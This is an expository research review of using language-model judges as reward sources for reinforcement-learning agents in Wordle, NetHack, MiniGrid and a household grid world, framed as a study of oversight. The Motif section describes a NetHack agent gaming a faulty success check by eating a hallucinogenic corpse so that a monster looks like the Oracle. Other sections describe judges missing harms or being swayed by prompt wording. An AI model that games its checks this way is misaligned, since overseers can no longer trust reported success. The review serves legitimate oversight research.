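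### Why a judge's reward can be easier to learn from

A judge's feedback can train an agent as well as a correct reward, or better, because the correct reward may arrive too late to help much. In the key-and-door grid world, the agent gets a reward only at the goal. Suppose an untrained agent has a one in ten chance of completing each step in turn: picking up the key, opening the door, and reaching the goal. It will need about 1,000 attempts to get its first reward.

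The judge also rewards the agent for the key and the door, so the agent in this example gets its first reward after about ten attempts. Once it fetches the key reliably, it needs about ten more attempts to earn the reward for the door. In the actual experiment, the agent trained on AI feedback reached a high success rate in far fewer steps than the agent trained on the environment's reward.

The researchers tested the idea more generally by comparing the learned reward with a value function, which gives the discounted reward an agent can expect from each state onwards. If a judge's preferences reflect progress, its reward should be high where the value is high. In Wordle, they programmed a near-optimal player, estimated the values by playing out games, and found an almost perfect correlation. In NetHack and MetaWorld, the reward correlated better with agents' value functions from late in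 training than with those from early in training.

The Wordle result is the stronger evidence, because Klissarov and colleagues don't state which reward they used to train the agents in the other two environments. If those agents were trained on the judge's own reward, a rising correlation would be unsurprising, since their value functions would predict that same reward.

A formula in their appendix shows what a good estimate of value would be worth. Let h be the estimate, γ the discount factor and w a weight between 0 and 1. The agent trains on a changed reward,

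new reward = true reward + (1 − w) × γ × h(next state)

with the discount factor reduced to w × γ. At w = 1 this is the original problem. At w = 0 the agent looks only one move ahead and relies on h for everything after that.

In the mouse's sixteen-square maze, with γ = 0.9 and 10 points for the cheese, moving right from the start leads to a square worth 9, and moving up leads to a square worth 7.29. If h equals these values, the changed reward is 8.1 for going right and about 6.6 for going up, and the mouse needs no further exploration to choose correctly. But the square above the start is in the same row as the cheese, with a wall between them. If the judge overlooks the wall and sets h to 9.5 for that square, going up earns 8.55 and the mouse goes the wrong way. In theory, the largest error in h at any state bounds the bias in the agent's policy, so a judge that is right on average can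 still mislead the agent at one important square.

### Poor predictions of what an action does

GPT-4o might have played badly because it did not know what its actions would do. To test this, Klissarov and colleagues gave a model the current observation and an action, and asked it to pick the real next observation over a random one. In a second test, they gave it two successive observations and asked which of two actions had led from one to the other. The model did relatively poorly on both tests, where guessing would be right half the time.

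The model also had to predict the next observation outright, and it was right 65% of the time on MiniWob, 28% on Wordle and 0% on NetHack. These figures may understate the model's understanding. In Wordle the colours depend on a word the player hasn't seen, and in NetHack a step can reveal a room that nobody could have described in advance, so even an expert would score badly. The two-way choices are a fairer test, since a player who knows the game can reject a random observation without being able to predict the real one.

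The explanation would account for the gap between the two roles. A player has to identify which action leads to a better state, while a judge only has to recognise the better state, because the agent learns by trial and error how to get there. The researchers think the explanation could fit MiniWob, NetHack and MetaWorld, but that something else must also have limited the player's performance in Wordle.

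### Where the feedback failed

A language model judge can't recognise progress in a game it hasn't learned. Klissarov and colleagues created Eldrow, a version of Wordle in which the colours have different meanings, and found that the judge's preferences correlated very poorly with the values of a near-optimal player. When they added hints about the new rules to the prompt, the correlation returned to its earlier level. A person who didn't know that the colours had changed would make the same mistake, so the result is limited evidence about judging ability, but it does show that the judge relied on prior knowledge of Wordle. The researchers report only correlations for Eldrow, so how well an agent would learn from this feedback is untested.

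Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, might help detect such a gap in knowledge before training. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. The judge's perplexity was 5.06 on a description of the normal rules and 6.97 on the altered ones. That difference is small given how much the quality of the feedback changed, so perplexity looks like a weak warning sign.

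On the robot task of sweeping an object into a hole, agents trained on PaliGemma's feedback succeeded only 15% of the time. PaliGemma's perplexity on captions for images of the task was 16.03. The researchers had GPT-4o write captions for such images and fine-tuned PaliGemma to produce them. About 100 captioned images were enough for a large improvement, and PaliGemma lost little of its performance on four general tests of image understanding. When they instead fine-tuned PaliGemma to control the robot by imitating an expert, any large gain destroyed its other abilities. Fine-tuning on captions needs little data, but the missing knowledge came from a stronger model, so it doesn't help in the case this report is most concerned with, where the judge is the strongest model available.

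The remaining failures appeared when Klissarov and colleagues tried to make a NetHack agent explore. Motif, an earlier NetHack system with the same lead researcher, had divided the judge's reward by the cube of the number of times the agent had seen an observation in that game, so a second sighting earned an eighth of the reward. Such counting is difficult in many practical settings, so the researchers tried to get the same effect by asking the judge to favour play that didn't repeat itself. This worked about as well as counting, but only under two conditions.

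The first condition was that the judge kept supplying preferences during training. Performance collapsed when preferences were collected only once, at the start, probably because the policy changed so often. Their theory is consistent with this, since one of its error terms averages the errors in h over the states that the new policy visits. Preferences collected in advance can still work. Motif fixed its reward model before training, but it also had the count to discourage repetition.

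The second condition was a reward that accounted for the agent's recent history. If a mouse paces between two squares near the cheese, each observation on its own looks like good progress, so a reward that depends only on the current observation can't reflect the repetition. The judge therefore compared short sequences of play, and the reward model used sequences as well. Without this, the agent performed as poorly as it did with preferences collected once.

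It isn't clear how much of the success came from the new instruction. The prompt the researchers print for this experiment is identical to their ordinary NetHack prompt, with no mention of repetition.

### How fair was the comparison?

GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini played, while Llama, Qwen and PaliGemma judged, so no model did both. In one respect this strengthens the result, because the weaker models were the ones that succeeded. But it doesn't show whether the same model can fail as a player and succeed as a judge on the same task, which a test of oversight has to establish. Llama 3 would probably have played NetHack no better than GPT-4o did, but the study didn't test this.

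The two sides also differed in practice. The judged agent improved over a long training run, which in NetHack can last hundreds of millions of steps. GPT-4o saw a few examples and then had to play. Klissarov and colleagues respond to this in an appendix, where they fine-tune a language model as a player and limit every method to the same number of samples from the environment. They don't name the environment. Success rates were as follows:

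| Method | 128,000 samples | 256,000 samples | 1 million samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained to play by reinforcement learning | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| Language model trained to play by imitating an expert | 10% | 13% | 87% |
| Separate agent trained on AI feedback | 22% | 48% | 72% |

The judged agent did far better than the player when both had equal practice and no expert to copy, but the player overtook it when given plenty of expert data, using about 350 times as much computing. Lack of practice therefore doesn't explain the whole gap, but the table doesn't show that judging is easier than playing. The 9% reflects how slowly a large language model learns from trial and error, and the researchers note that it was very sensitive to the training settings. A small network might learn faster with any reasonable reward.

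GPT-4o's results hardly changed when the researchers added the learned reward to its prompt as it played. This addresses another possible objection, that the player never saw the judge's assessments.

The comparison between 89.93 and 86.3 is more informative about oversight, because the type of agent and the amount of practice are the same and only the source of the reward differs. The comparison with GPT-4o mainly shows that a strong 2024 model could not do these tasks well without training.

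### Extra feedback can make a player worse

Yang, Leitner and Burke (2025), in *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making*, looked more closely at what happens when a model receives feedback in its prompt. They had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, move an agent to a green square in MiniGrid, the family of grid worlds that the key-and-door task comes from. They started with a basic prompt and added information step by step: a request to reason, a record of what earlier moves had done, the rewards so far, and the model's own summary of its strategy. These are the success rates for Llama over 100 attempts of at most 100 steps:

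| Player | 5 × 5, open | 16 × 16, open | 9 × 9, with a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 44% | 11% | 6% |
| Llama, basic prompt | 98% | 98% | 31% |
| Llama, with reasoning and a record of moves | 96% | 64% | 22% |
| Llama, with rewards as well | 95% | 79% | 30% |
| Llama, with its own strategy summary as well | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent trained on the true reward | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Performance declined unevenly. Rewards recovered some of what was lost by adding the record of moves, but Llama's performance collapsed when it was given its own summaries, falling below that of random moves on all three boards. Qwen's results were erratic. On the smallest board, they fell from 92% to 0% when the researchers added the record of moves, but were back at 88% with everything included. This swing suggests that the model was as sensitive to the form of the prompt as to the information in it.

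The wall caused more failures than the size of the board. Llama crossed a large open board almost every time, but usually failed when it first had to find a gap in the wall. QwQ 32B, a larger model trained to reason at length, planned a correct route across the large open board but produced no plan for the board with the wall. A judge that ranks two failed attempts in a maze also has to recognize when a wall forces a detour.

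Yang and colleagues conclude that language models can't plan or reason effectively on their own. Their results support this for small models in 2025. Feedback that fails in a prompt can still succeed as a reward, and the results suggest this is because training can average over many noisy assessments, while a model reading its prompt has to interpret each one as it comes.

### What models can play in 2026

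On 21 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra won a game of NetHack on its third attempt, in 37,140 game turns. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, believes this is the first recorded win by a language-model agent. Astra had written its own harness, the software that connects a model to a game. The harness let it send several keypresses at once, automate tedious work with small programs and keep notes in files. Astra could also consult the game's source code. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports that four Gemini 4 agents finished Minecraft in a similar way in October. They wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times.

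Language models can now play NetHack. BALROG, a public set of games for testing language models, still describes them as struggling with it, which remains accurate for models that play one keypress at a time. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, including Klissarov, measured how much the available actions matter by giving 14 models either NetHack's basic commands or 78 ready-made skills, such as exploring a level or fighting a monster, each of which runs a short program. On a scale of progress derived from human games, the models averaged 0.69% with basic commands and 1.98% with skills. GPT-5, the strongest of them, reached the fourth level of the dungeon in 3% of games with commands and in 84% with skills.

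The 2024 comparison restricted its player to basic actions. This kept the four environments comparable, but it probably also explains much of GPT-4o's failure. Whether a model can do a task always depends on the tools it has, so an experimenter who wants to show that a judge can't do the task should let it try with good tools.

Cupiał and colleagues also tested GPT-5 in MiniHack, which turns parts of NetHack into short exercises. With skills, it almost always found its way through rooms joined by corridors. But the exploration skill does the step-by-step navigation in code, so this is weaker evidence about mazes than it appears. On the hardest exercise, which combines navigation, fighting and using items, GPT-5 succeeded in 25% of games with skills and in none without them.

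A search program of a few lines can solve any plain maze small enough to fit in a prompt, and a model that can write its own NetHack software can certainly write one. GPT-4's 10% therefore no longer describes what a frontier model with tools can do on plain mazes in 2026.

Newer models also cope much better with unfamiliar rules. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and wrote out the rules of each game as compact logical statements. At its highest reasoning effort, it scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 98.6% when the harness preserved its earlier reasoning. A judge with this ability might notice for itself that the colours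 in Eldrow had changed, if it saw enough play. Other companies' models have also improved at grid puzzles. In August, Quesma (2026) reported large gains for Grok, Gemini Flash and DeepSeek models on Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around.

This makes the older experiments harder to repeat as tests of oversight. With Astra as the judge, a NetHack agent would have a supervisor that can win the game. An experimenter who wants a judge that can't do the task now has to take away its tools, choose a harder task or use a weaker model. Using a weaker model is realistic, because people often choose small judges to save money, and small models still play badly. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), a study of cheap models on a newly invented strategy game, found that an agent restricted to legal moves can play worse than chance.

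Practice still gives trained agents an advantage over even strong language models. Epoch AI, a research group, had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 play the card game Earthborne Rangers 30 times in a row, and encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. Their scores did not improve and stayed far below the expert's 20 out of 21. A model may gain little from replaying a game if its weights do not change, whereas reinforcement learning updates the policy after each judged attempt.

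## Llama 2 as judge of a NetHack agent

A language model that plays NetHack badly can still know a lot about the game, and that knowledge can supply a reward for reinforcement learning. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) asked Meta's Llama 2 70B to compare short messages from the game, then trained an agent on the model's preferences. The agent got a higher game score than one trained on the score directly. When the researchers added a reward for finding a character called the Oracle, the agent learned to eat a hallucinogenic corpse and wait until another monster looked like the Oracle.

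### What Llama 2 saw

NetHack's text display marks the player with @ and most monsters with letters. The player has one life and wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and escaping with it. On 10% to 20% of screens, the game also prints a short message, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" Llama 2 compared these messages two at a time, without access to the map or the agent's actions.

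The messages came from agents trained with a standard algorithm to maximise the game score. In each of ten training runs, the researchers recorded 100 games after every 100 million steps. This gave them about 10 million observations, from which they drew 500,000 pairs. The data included no scores or actions.

The prompt instructed Llama 2 to recall what it knew about NetHack and to favour agents that raise the score, for example by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down stairs. Llama 2 then had to analyse two messages and choose the first, the second or neither. Its reasoning was not always sound. In one printed example, it compared "It's solid stone." with a message about a staircase up and an orcish helm. It sensibly chose the staircase message, but partly because a staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon, even though this one led up.

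Llama 2 could at least describe NetHack in detail when the researchers asked what the game was, whereas FLAN-T5 XXL, another language model, called it a first-person shooter.

### From preferences to a reward

Klissarov and colleagues trained a reward model to predict Llama 2's choices from the message alone, using the Bradley–Terry loss. Its raw output would have made a poor reward, so they corrected it in several ways.

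Llama 2 can choose neither message, which counts as a tie. Many pairs contain no useful information, such as a blank message and "It's solid stone." If Llama 2 had to pick a winner from such a pair, the reward model would learn from an arbitrary answer.

A threshold guards against mistakes in the lower part of the ranking. The researchers rescaled the reward model's output to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, then set the reward to zero for every message below the median. This also removes the penalties, so messages about kicking a kitten, which were among the lowest ranked, earn the agent zero instead of a penalty.

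The last correction divides the reward by the cube of N, the number of times the message has appeared in the current game:

```
reward = r(message) / N³     if r(message) is at or above the median
reward = 0                   otherwise
```

This guards against an agent that repeats one rewarding event. Suppose "The door opens." has a value of 1.5. The agent earns 1.5 for the first door, 0.19 for the second and 0.06 for the third. Since 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … adds up to about 1.2, opening doors forever would earn it only about 1.8 in total, and it would have to make something else happen to earn much more.

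Without the count, the method failed. Llama 2 favoured messages about armour and weapons, because picking up equipment is good strategy. But the agent couldn't use these objects with the actions available to it, so it got stuck in endless loops, pursuing goals it could not achieve. Llama 2 had no information about what the agent could do, so its preferences were wrong for this agent, though they would have been reasonable for a human player.

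### A higher score without the score

Over ten runs, the agent trained only on the judge's reward averaged a higher game score than the agent trained on the score itself. An agent trained on both did best.

Because new levels and the gold in them earn points, the score-trained agent went down the dungeon quickly and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The agent trained on the judge's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. It killed its pet in 33.4% of games, compared with 99.4% for the score-trained agent. Killing the pet earns points and leaves more monsters for the agent to score from. The 33.4% figure has a margin of 25 points, so the rate varied widely between runs. The threshold may be part of the reason, since it leaves the agent with no penalty for hurting the pet.

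The judge's reward was not fully independent of the game score, because the prompt mentioned the score and the messages came from agents trained on it. Those agents didn't need to be good, however. When the researchers discarded every pair with an observation from a game that scored above 700, an agent trained on both the judge's reward and the score did almost as well as before.

The score is also a limited measure of play. In *MaestroMotif*, Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024) found that agents trained to maximise it rarely reached important places in the dungeon or did any trading, even when they scored well. A more convincing result comes from tasks that give a reward only when the agent reaches the third or fourth level. Agents trained on that task reward alone never succeeded, and neither did agents with an added bonus for novelty. Agents trained on the judge's reward made substantial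 progress. On an easier version, which gives the task reward at the second level, they learned faster than the agents with the novelty bonus but ended up with a lower success rate.

### How the agent hacked the oracle task

The Oracle lives between the fifth and ninth levels of the dungeon, and the environment pays 50 for reaching it. No earlier agent had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. With the judge's reward and the environment's reward combined, the success rate rose to about 30%. Then the researchers looked at how the agent was succeeding and found that it almost never left the first level. It did the following instead:

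1. It survived for thousands of steps until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It killed the mold and ate the corpse. While the agent hallucinates, monsters look like other characters from the game.
3. It found another monster and avoided attacking it, even if the monster attacked first.
4. If the agent lived long enough and was still hallucinating, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle. The environment checked only whether a nearby character appeared to be the Oracle, so it counted the task as complete.

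The agent was exploiting the environment's reward, whose programmed success check produced a false positive without any involvement from Llama 2. But an agent trained only on the environment's reward did not discover the trick. An agent must fight well and survive a long time before the trick works, and this agent had learned to do both from the judge's reward.

Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, in which two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour when optimised separately lead to misaligned behaviour when an agent optimises their sum. The name is useful, but it makes the two rewards look more alike than they were. The environment's reward was already faulty, and it seemed harmless on its own because an agent trained on it never succeeded, either legitimately or by exploiting the flaw. A more skilful agent might have found the same exploit without a judge's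 feedback. Whether the problem lay in the combination or in the environment's reward, testing each reward separately would have missed it.

The reward weights may explain why the agent kept using the trick once it had found it. The researchers multiplied the environment's reward by 10 and the judge's by 0.1. Completing the task therefore earned the agent 500, while the first appearance of a message scoring one standard deviation above average earned it 0.1. After a few successes, the judge's reward could do little to change the agent's behavior.

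Hallucination may even have increased the agent's reward from the judge. It changes the monster names in messages, and every new message starts with a fresh count, so a hallucinating agent could earn full reward for events that would otherwise count as repeats. The researchers don't report testing this, but they could by replacing every monster name with the same word before counting.

Nothing in the system could detect the trick. Llama 2 had labelled its pairs before the agent's training began, and it was shown only isolated messages from other agents. A judge shown whole games might have detected that the agent was completing a deep-dungeon task on the first level.

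The researchers then corrected the check to count success only if the agent stood beside the Oracle and was not hallucinating. An agent trained on both rewards could still learn this version, but it succeeded less often than before. An agent trained on the judge's reward alone did only slightly better than the baselines. So the judge's guidance helped with the intended task, but the original 30% does not measure how much.

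### What a reworded prompt changed

Klissarov and colleagues also wrote a second prompt with the same goal and nearly the same meaning. In it, they called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked Llama 2 to summarize each one's meaning and obvious effect, and told it to comment on its uncertainty. With this prompt and the original, faulty success check, the agent went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle.

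Rewording the prompt changed Llama 2's preferences, which changed the reward and led the agent to a different solution. Neither prompt mentioned hallucination, so comparing them would have given no reason to expect that only one agent would cheat. Trying the prompts on another task might not have helped either, because the rewording made no significant difference to the game score. The researchers suggest that wording matters more when only a narrow range of behaviour counts as success.

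This result comes from one rewording on one task, so it shows that similar instructions can produce very different agents, but not how often they do. It also doesn't show that the second prompt is safe, since an agent could still have found the faulty check. Prompt wording also causes problems when GPT-4o-mini judges harm to a cat in a household grid world.

The prompt's instructions broadly predicted the agent's behaviour. When the prompt favoured gold, the agent collected 106% more of it than with a prompt that contained no hints. A prompt favouring combat led to 150% more kills, and one favouring descent led to 17% more descents. But the combat prompt, which was meant to produce an agent that fights monsters, also led the judge to give a higher ranking to a message asking the player to confirm an attack on the little dog, the player's pet.

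### Do larger judges train better agents?

Agents reached the third level more often as the judge grew from Llama 2 7B to 13B to 70B. Agents trained with the 70B judge also succeeded much more consistently than the others on the oracle task, but this is poor evidence that the larger judge gave better supervision. The oracle result seems to come from the original prompt and success check, which produced the hallucinating agent, so the 70B judge may have trained the agents that were best at exploiting the check.

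Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, repeated the comparison with newer models. Over five runs, they found no significant difference between Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B as judges on either the game score or the oracle task. They concluded that the 8B model evaluates messages well enough for these tasks. A larger judge presumably helps only when the smaller one misjudges many messages, and messages from the first few levels are fairly easy to judge.

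### Judging the agent's own messages

Zheng and colleagues objected that Motif needs a collection of varied games before training starts. Recording those games took an extra billion steps and required a score to train on, which is awkward for a method meant for tasks without a good reward. Their system, ONI, has Llama 3.1 8B label messages from the agent's own games during training. The judge runs on a separate machine so the agent never waits for it. In a run of 2 billion steps, it labelled about 810,000 messages, or one for every 2,500 steps.

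They compared three uses of these labels. The simplest stored each message in a table as helpful or unhelpful and gave no reward for messages not yet in it. The second trained a classifier on the same labels, and the third used pairwise preferences, as Motif does. The classifier matched Motif on everything except the oracle task, where it still did well. The table came close, and preferences brought no significant gain over the classifier. With only 1% of the labels, the table's performance collapsed but the classifier's held up, because a classifier can generalise to messages it has not seen.

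This seems at odds with the 2024 comparison by Klissarov and colleagues, in which scores from 0 to 5 worked much worse than preferences on NetHack. One possible explanation is that a yes-or-no label on a short message leaves less room for inconsistency than a score does. ONI also kept the division by the cube of the count, whereas the 2024 experiments with preferences collected during training were an attempt to do without it.

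The choice of pairs mattered more than the extra information in a preference. When ONI removed duplicate messages before forming pairs, the agent failed to learn. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the blank message was the cause. It appears constantly in play, but after duplicates were removed it was only one of about 70,000 distinct messages, so the reward model had few examples of the message whose reward the agent received most often.

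They also tested whether the tasks needed a judge by replacing it with a crude similarity score, which adds up stored word vectors for the message and for the written goal and measures how close the two sums are. With the count included, this reward tracked or matched Motif and ONI. Without the count, it never succeeded on any of the three tasks where they tried it. The count alone is not enough either, since giving every message the same value in the Motif experiments led to no meaningful progress on the oracle task. An agent in early NetHack therefore needs some indication of which messages are good, but comparing words can provide most of it.

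The language model was worth using when the goal included a prohibition. Zheng and colleagues asked for one agent that collects gold without fighting and another that fights without collecting gold. Word similarity produced two agents with almost identical behaviour, because both goals use much the same words. With Llama 3.1 as judge, the agents behaved differently, each leaning toward its own goal.

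ONI's results on the oracle task are open to the same doubt as Motif's. Zheng and colleagues knew that agents could exploit the task, but kept it as a hard test of exploration.

### One judged reward for each skill

*MaestroMotif* uses a separate reward for each skill because a single reward becomes hard to learn from when a task has many parts. The researchers described five skills in words: exploring a level, going down, going up, trading with shopkeepers and using altars. Llama 3.1 70B judged observations separately for each skill, which gave five reward models. The larger Llama 3.1 405B wrote the code that starts and stops each skill and chooses between them.

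Messages alone no longer gave the judge enough context, so the researchers added the dungeon level, the player's experience level and what had changed over the last 100 steps. Judging climbing, for example, requires information about which way the agent went, which a message like "You kill the newt!" doesn't provide.

The researchers then tested agents on reaching particular places. The Motif agents in the table learned from a single reward for each destination, based on Llama 2's judgments, and received no reward from the environment.

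| Destination | Llama playing directly | Trained on task reward and score | Motif | MaestroMotif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines, a side branch | 0.1% | 3.2% | 9% | 46% |
| Delphi, the Oracle's level | 0% | 0% | 2% | 29% |
| Minetown, a town in the Mines | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7.2% |

These results partly fill a gap in the 2024 comparison, where no model served as both player and judge. Here Llama models did both, and did better as judges. The difference between the first and last columns overstates the value of judging, because MaestroMotif also relied on people to choose the skills and a larger model to write code combining them. Motif is a fairer comparison. Its agents did better than the Llama player on two of the three destinations, but they had several days of GPU time to train for each one and still usually failed.

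MaestroMotif's agents received no reward for reaching the Oracle's actual level, but the Delphi row shows that they reached it about as often as the first Motif agent passed the faulty check.

Most of the skills failed to reach high reward when the researchers trained each one in separate games. When the agent instead switched between skills within a game, it learned the basic ones first and used them to reach places where it could practise the others. It needed to reach those places because, for example, even correct judgements about trading can't help an agent that never meets a shopkeeper.

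### When the judge doesn't know the goal

The original Motif experiments included a prompt with no hints about how to play NetHack, so Llama 2 had to infer what counted as progress. The resulting agent scored well in the game, though adding a single sentence of hints to the prompt improved its score considerably. Llama 2 could judge progress without hints because its training data included text about NetHack, which people have discussed online for decades.

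Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) write in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey that covers Motif, ONI and MaestroMotif, that such methods assume the pretrained model already knows something about the environment. They expect this assumption to hold more widely as developers train models on more material.

In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) used Motif as a baseline for agents that have to plan in a series of new environments, and did not tell the judge the goal. The reward model predicted preferences correctly 50.2% of the time, which is no better than guessing. A judge that knew the goal might have done much better, so this doesn't show that Motif can't work outside NetHack. But a reward model at chance gives an agent nothing to learn from, and researchers can detect this before reinforcement learning begins by testing the model on held-out preferences.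 The same test would not have caught the problem with the hallucinating agent, because its reward model could have predicted Llama 2's preferences perfectly.

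## GPT-4o-mini as judge of harm in a household grid world

A judge can also assess how an agent behaves on the way to its goal. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback on Alignment with Human Values*, Whittingham showed GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, images of a household robot fetching fruit and asked whether the robot's actions aligned with human values. The robot could run over a cat, which the prompt didn't mention. After training on these verdicts, the robot killed the cat in 3.1% of episodes, down from 62.4%. Whittingham self-published the project, which took four weeks and had a budget of about $100.

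### The robot, the fruit and the cat

The game is a modified version of Homegrid, a simulated home of 14 × 12 squares. At the start of each episode, the program places the robot and the fruit at random and puts the cat close to the straight line between them. If the robot enters the cat's square, a blood stain replaces the cat. The episode ends when the robot faces the fruit or after 100 steps.

Whittingham first trained the robot only to find the fruit quickly. It received a reward of 1 − 0.9 × t/100 for facing the fruit at step t and no other reward. Finding the fruit in 11 steps earned 0.901, and a two-step detour around the cat reduced that to 0.883. Killing the cat carried no penalty, so the reward slightly favored the direct route. The robot found the fruit in 99.0% of episodes, and the cat survived in 37.6%.

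### 200 mistakes in 10,000 verdicts

Whittingham then gave GPT-4o-mini the images from 10,000 of these episodes, one image per step, at a total cost of $20. The prompt asked the model to describe what happened in the images, say whether the actions of the "domestic helper robot" aligned with human values, and finally answer yes or no, which was the only answer that counted.

| GPT-4o-mini's verdict | Cat survived | Cat died |
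|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 3,748 | 188 |
| Not aligned | 12 | 6,052 |
| Total | 3,760 | 6,240 |

GPT-4o-mini missed 188 of 6,240 deaths (3.0%), which are the false positives, and judged 12 of 3,760 harmless episodes harmful (0.3%). Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.96, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4's verdicts in the maze. The two tasks were very different, though, because GPT-4o-mini only had to detect a red stain.

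GPT-4o-mini typically mistook the blood for a spill. In one answer that Whittingham prints, it described the robot moving towards a red stain, possibly to clean it up, and praised the robot's "proactive approach to cleanliness". It could also get the order of events wrong in such cases. The robot had moved towards a living cat and then away from the stain. Whittingham argues that a human supervisor would have understood what happened from the before and after images, or at least disapproved to be safe.

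The correct verdicts don't prove that GPT-4o-mini recognised that the robot had killed the cat, either. In this game, a stain appears only when the robot has crushed the cat, so a judge that labelled every episode with a stain harmful would make no mistakes. In the successful example that Whittingham prints, the model's response mentions a cat, a "violent incident" and a bloodstain, but not the cat's death. Adding episodes in which spilled juice leaves a stain would show how much the verdicts depend on the stain.

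Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, found a confusion of this kind in driving simulators. They studied a safety score based on how closely a camera image matches captions about safe and dangerous driving. In a racing simulator, the score fell about 20 steps before a collision, but it fell more when hazards were far away than when they were near. It mainly tracked whether the image still looked like a racing car on a track. In another simulator, replacing the score's output with a constant during training made no detectable difference in accidents. A safer agent is therefore weak evidence that its judge can detect danger.

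### Two rounds of training

The robot needed about a million episodes of training, which would have cost some $2,000 to judge directly. Whittingham instead trained a reward model on 8,000 of the labelled episodes, and it agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 97.6% of the other 2,000. It worked from the game's record of positions, not from the images. Its output was a probability of approval, which Whittingham converted to a yes or no at a threshold of 0.5. The robot's reward at the end of an episode was then:

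```
verdict "not aligned":                            0
verdict "aligned", robot facing fruit at step t:  1 − c × t/100
verdict "aligned", time ran out:                  r
```

If the robot killed the cat, it now lost the whole reward for finding the fruit, so a short detour was well worth taking. The robot received a small reward, r, if it failed to find the fruit but did no harm. Whittingham kept r very low in the first round so that the robot wouldn't learn to wait until time ran out. In the second round, Whittingham raised r to encourage harmless behaviour and lowered c so that even the slowest success earned 0.2, still more than a harmless failure.

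| | Fruit reward only | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| r | none | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Cat survived | 37.6% | 93.6% | 96.9% |
| Fruit found | 99.0% | 89.9% | 94.1% |
| Average steps | 11.5 | 20.7 | 17.2 |

Each round continued training the previous policy for another 13 million steps. The second round therefore combined new reward settings with more training, and the results don't show which helped. Whittingham also reports only one training run, and a repeat might have produced a noticeably better or worse robot.

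A robot can also protect the cat by staying where it is. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) warns of the same problem in driving, where an agent can lower its safety cost by making less progress. Whittingham's final robot sometimes hesitated, apparently to avoid going near the cat. But it failed to find the fruit in only 5.9% of episodes, so inaction can't explain the 59-point rise in the cat's survival. Whittingham doesn't report how often the robot found the fruit and spared the cat in the same episode. The separate figures imply it did both in 91.0% to 94.1% of episodes, compared with at most 37.6% before it received AI feedback.

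### Why does the cat still die?

The final robot killed the cat in 3.1% of episodes, and GPT-4o-mini missed 3.0% of deaths. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of all episodes and the second is a share of deaths.

If GPT-4o-mini missed deaths at random, its mistakes should have had almost no effect. A well-fitted reward model would give every death about a 3% chance of approval, and the threshold would turn that into a reward of zero. The robot would be rewarded for a death only if the mistakes were concentrated in a recognisable kind of episode, such as deaths in one part of the kitchen, and outnumbered the correct verdicts there. It could then learn to run over the cat in that spot to save time.

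The reward model's 97.6% agreement with GPT-4o-mini doesn't show whether it copied GPT-4o-mini's mistakes. GPT-4o-mini was wrong in 2.0% of episodes, so a reward model that only detected whether the cat had died would have agreed with it about 98.0% of the time. The result is equally compatible with a reward model that ignored nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes and one that copied some of them and added its own.

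The reward model may also have made new mistakes once the robot changed. It learned from episodes that nearly always ended quickly at the fruit, but the later robots took longer routes and ran out of time more often. Whittingham did not test the model's accuracy on these longer episodes, although 10,000 new labels would have cost only another $20.

Or the robot may not have finished learning. Deaths fell from 6.4% to 3.1% between the rounds, and Whittingham mentions no change to the reward model. So a lasting error in the verdicts probably did not cause at least half of the deaths after round 1.

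Running GPT-4o-mini and the reward model on the roughly 310 fatal episodes among the final 10,000 would show where the remaining problem lies. If both flagged nearly all of them as harmful, the problem would be in the robot's training. If the reward model approved many that GPT-4o-mini flagged, the problem would be in the reward model. Whittingham's results don't include these judgments.

### A standard of conduct

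GPT-4o-mini judged whether the robot's behavior was harmful, while a programmed reward taught the robot to find the fruit. The experiment shows that a judge can add a value, such as avoiding harm, that the programmer left out of the reward. It doesn't test whether a judge that can't navigate can supervise an agent learning to navigate, because GPT-4o-mini never had to plan a route or check whether the robot had reached its goal.

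That value was an easy one because almost everyone objects to running over a cat, and the game can detect it with a line of code. Whittingham used such a check to count deaths but didn't train a comparison robot on it. That comparison would have shown how much the errors in the AI feedback mattered.

The verdicts also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When an earlier version asked about actions that "violate" human values rather than "align with" them, nearly all the verdicts were negative. A judge that always disapproved would have been right in 62.4% of these episodes, but a robot can't learn from a reward that is always zero. This failure was at least visible before training, unlike the effect of the reworded prompt in NetHack.

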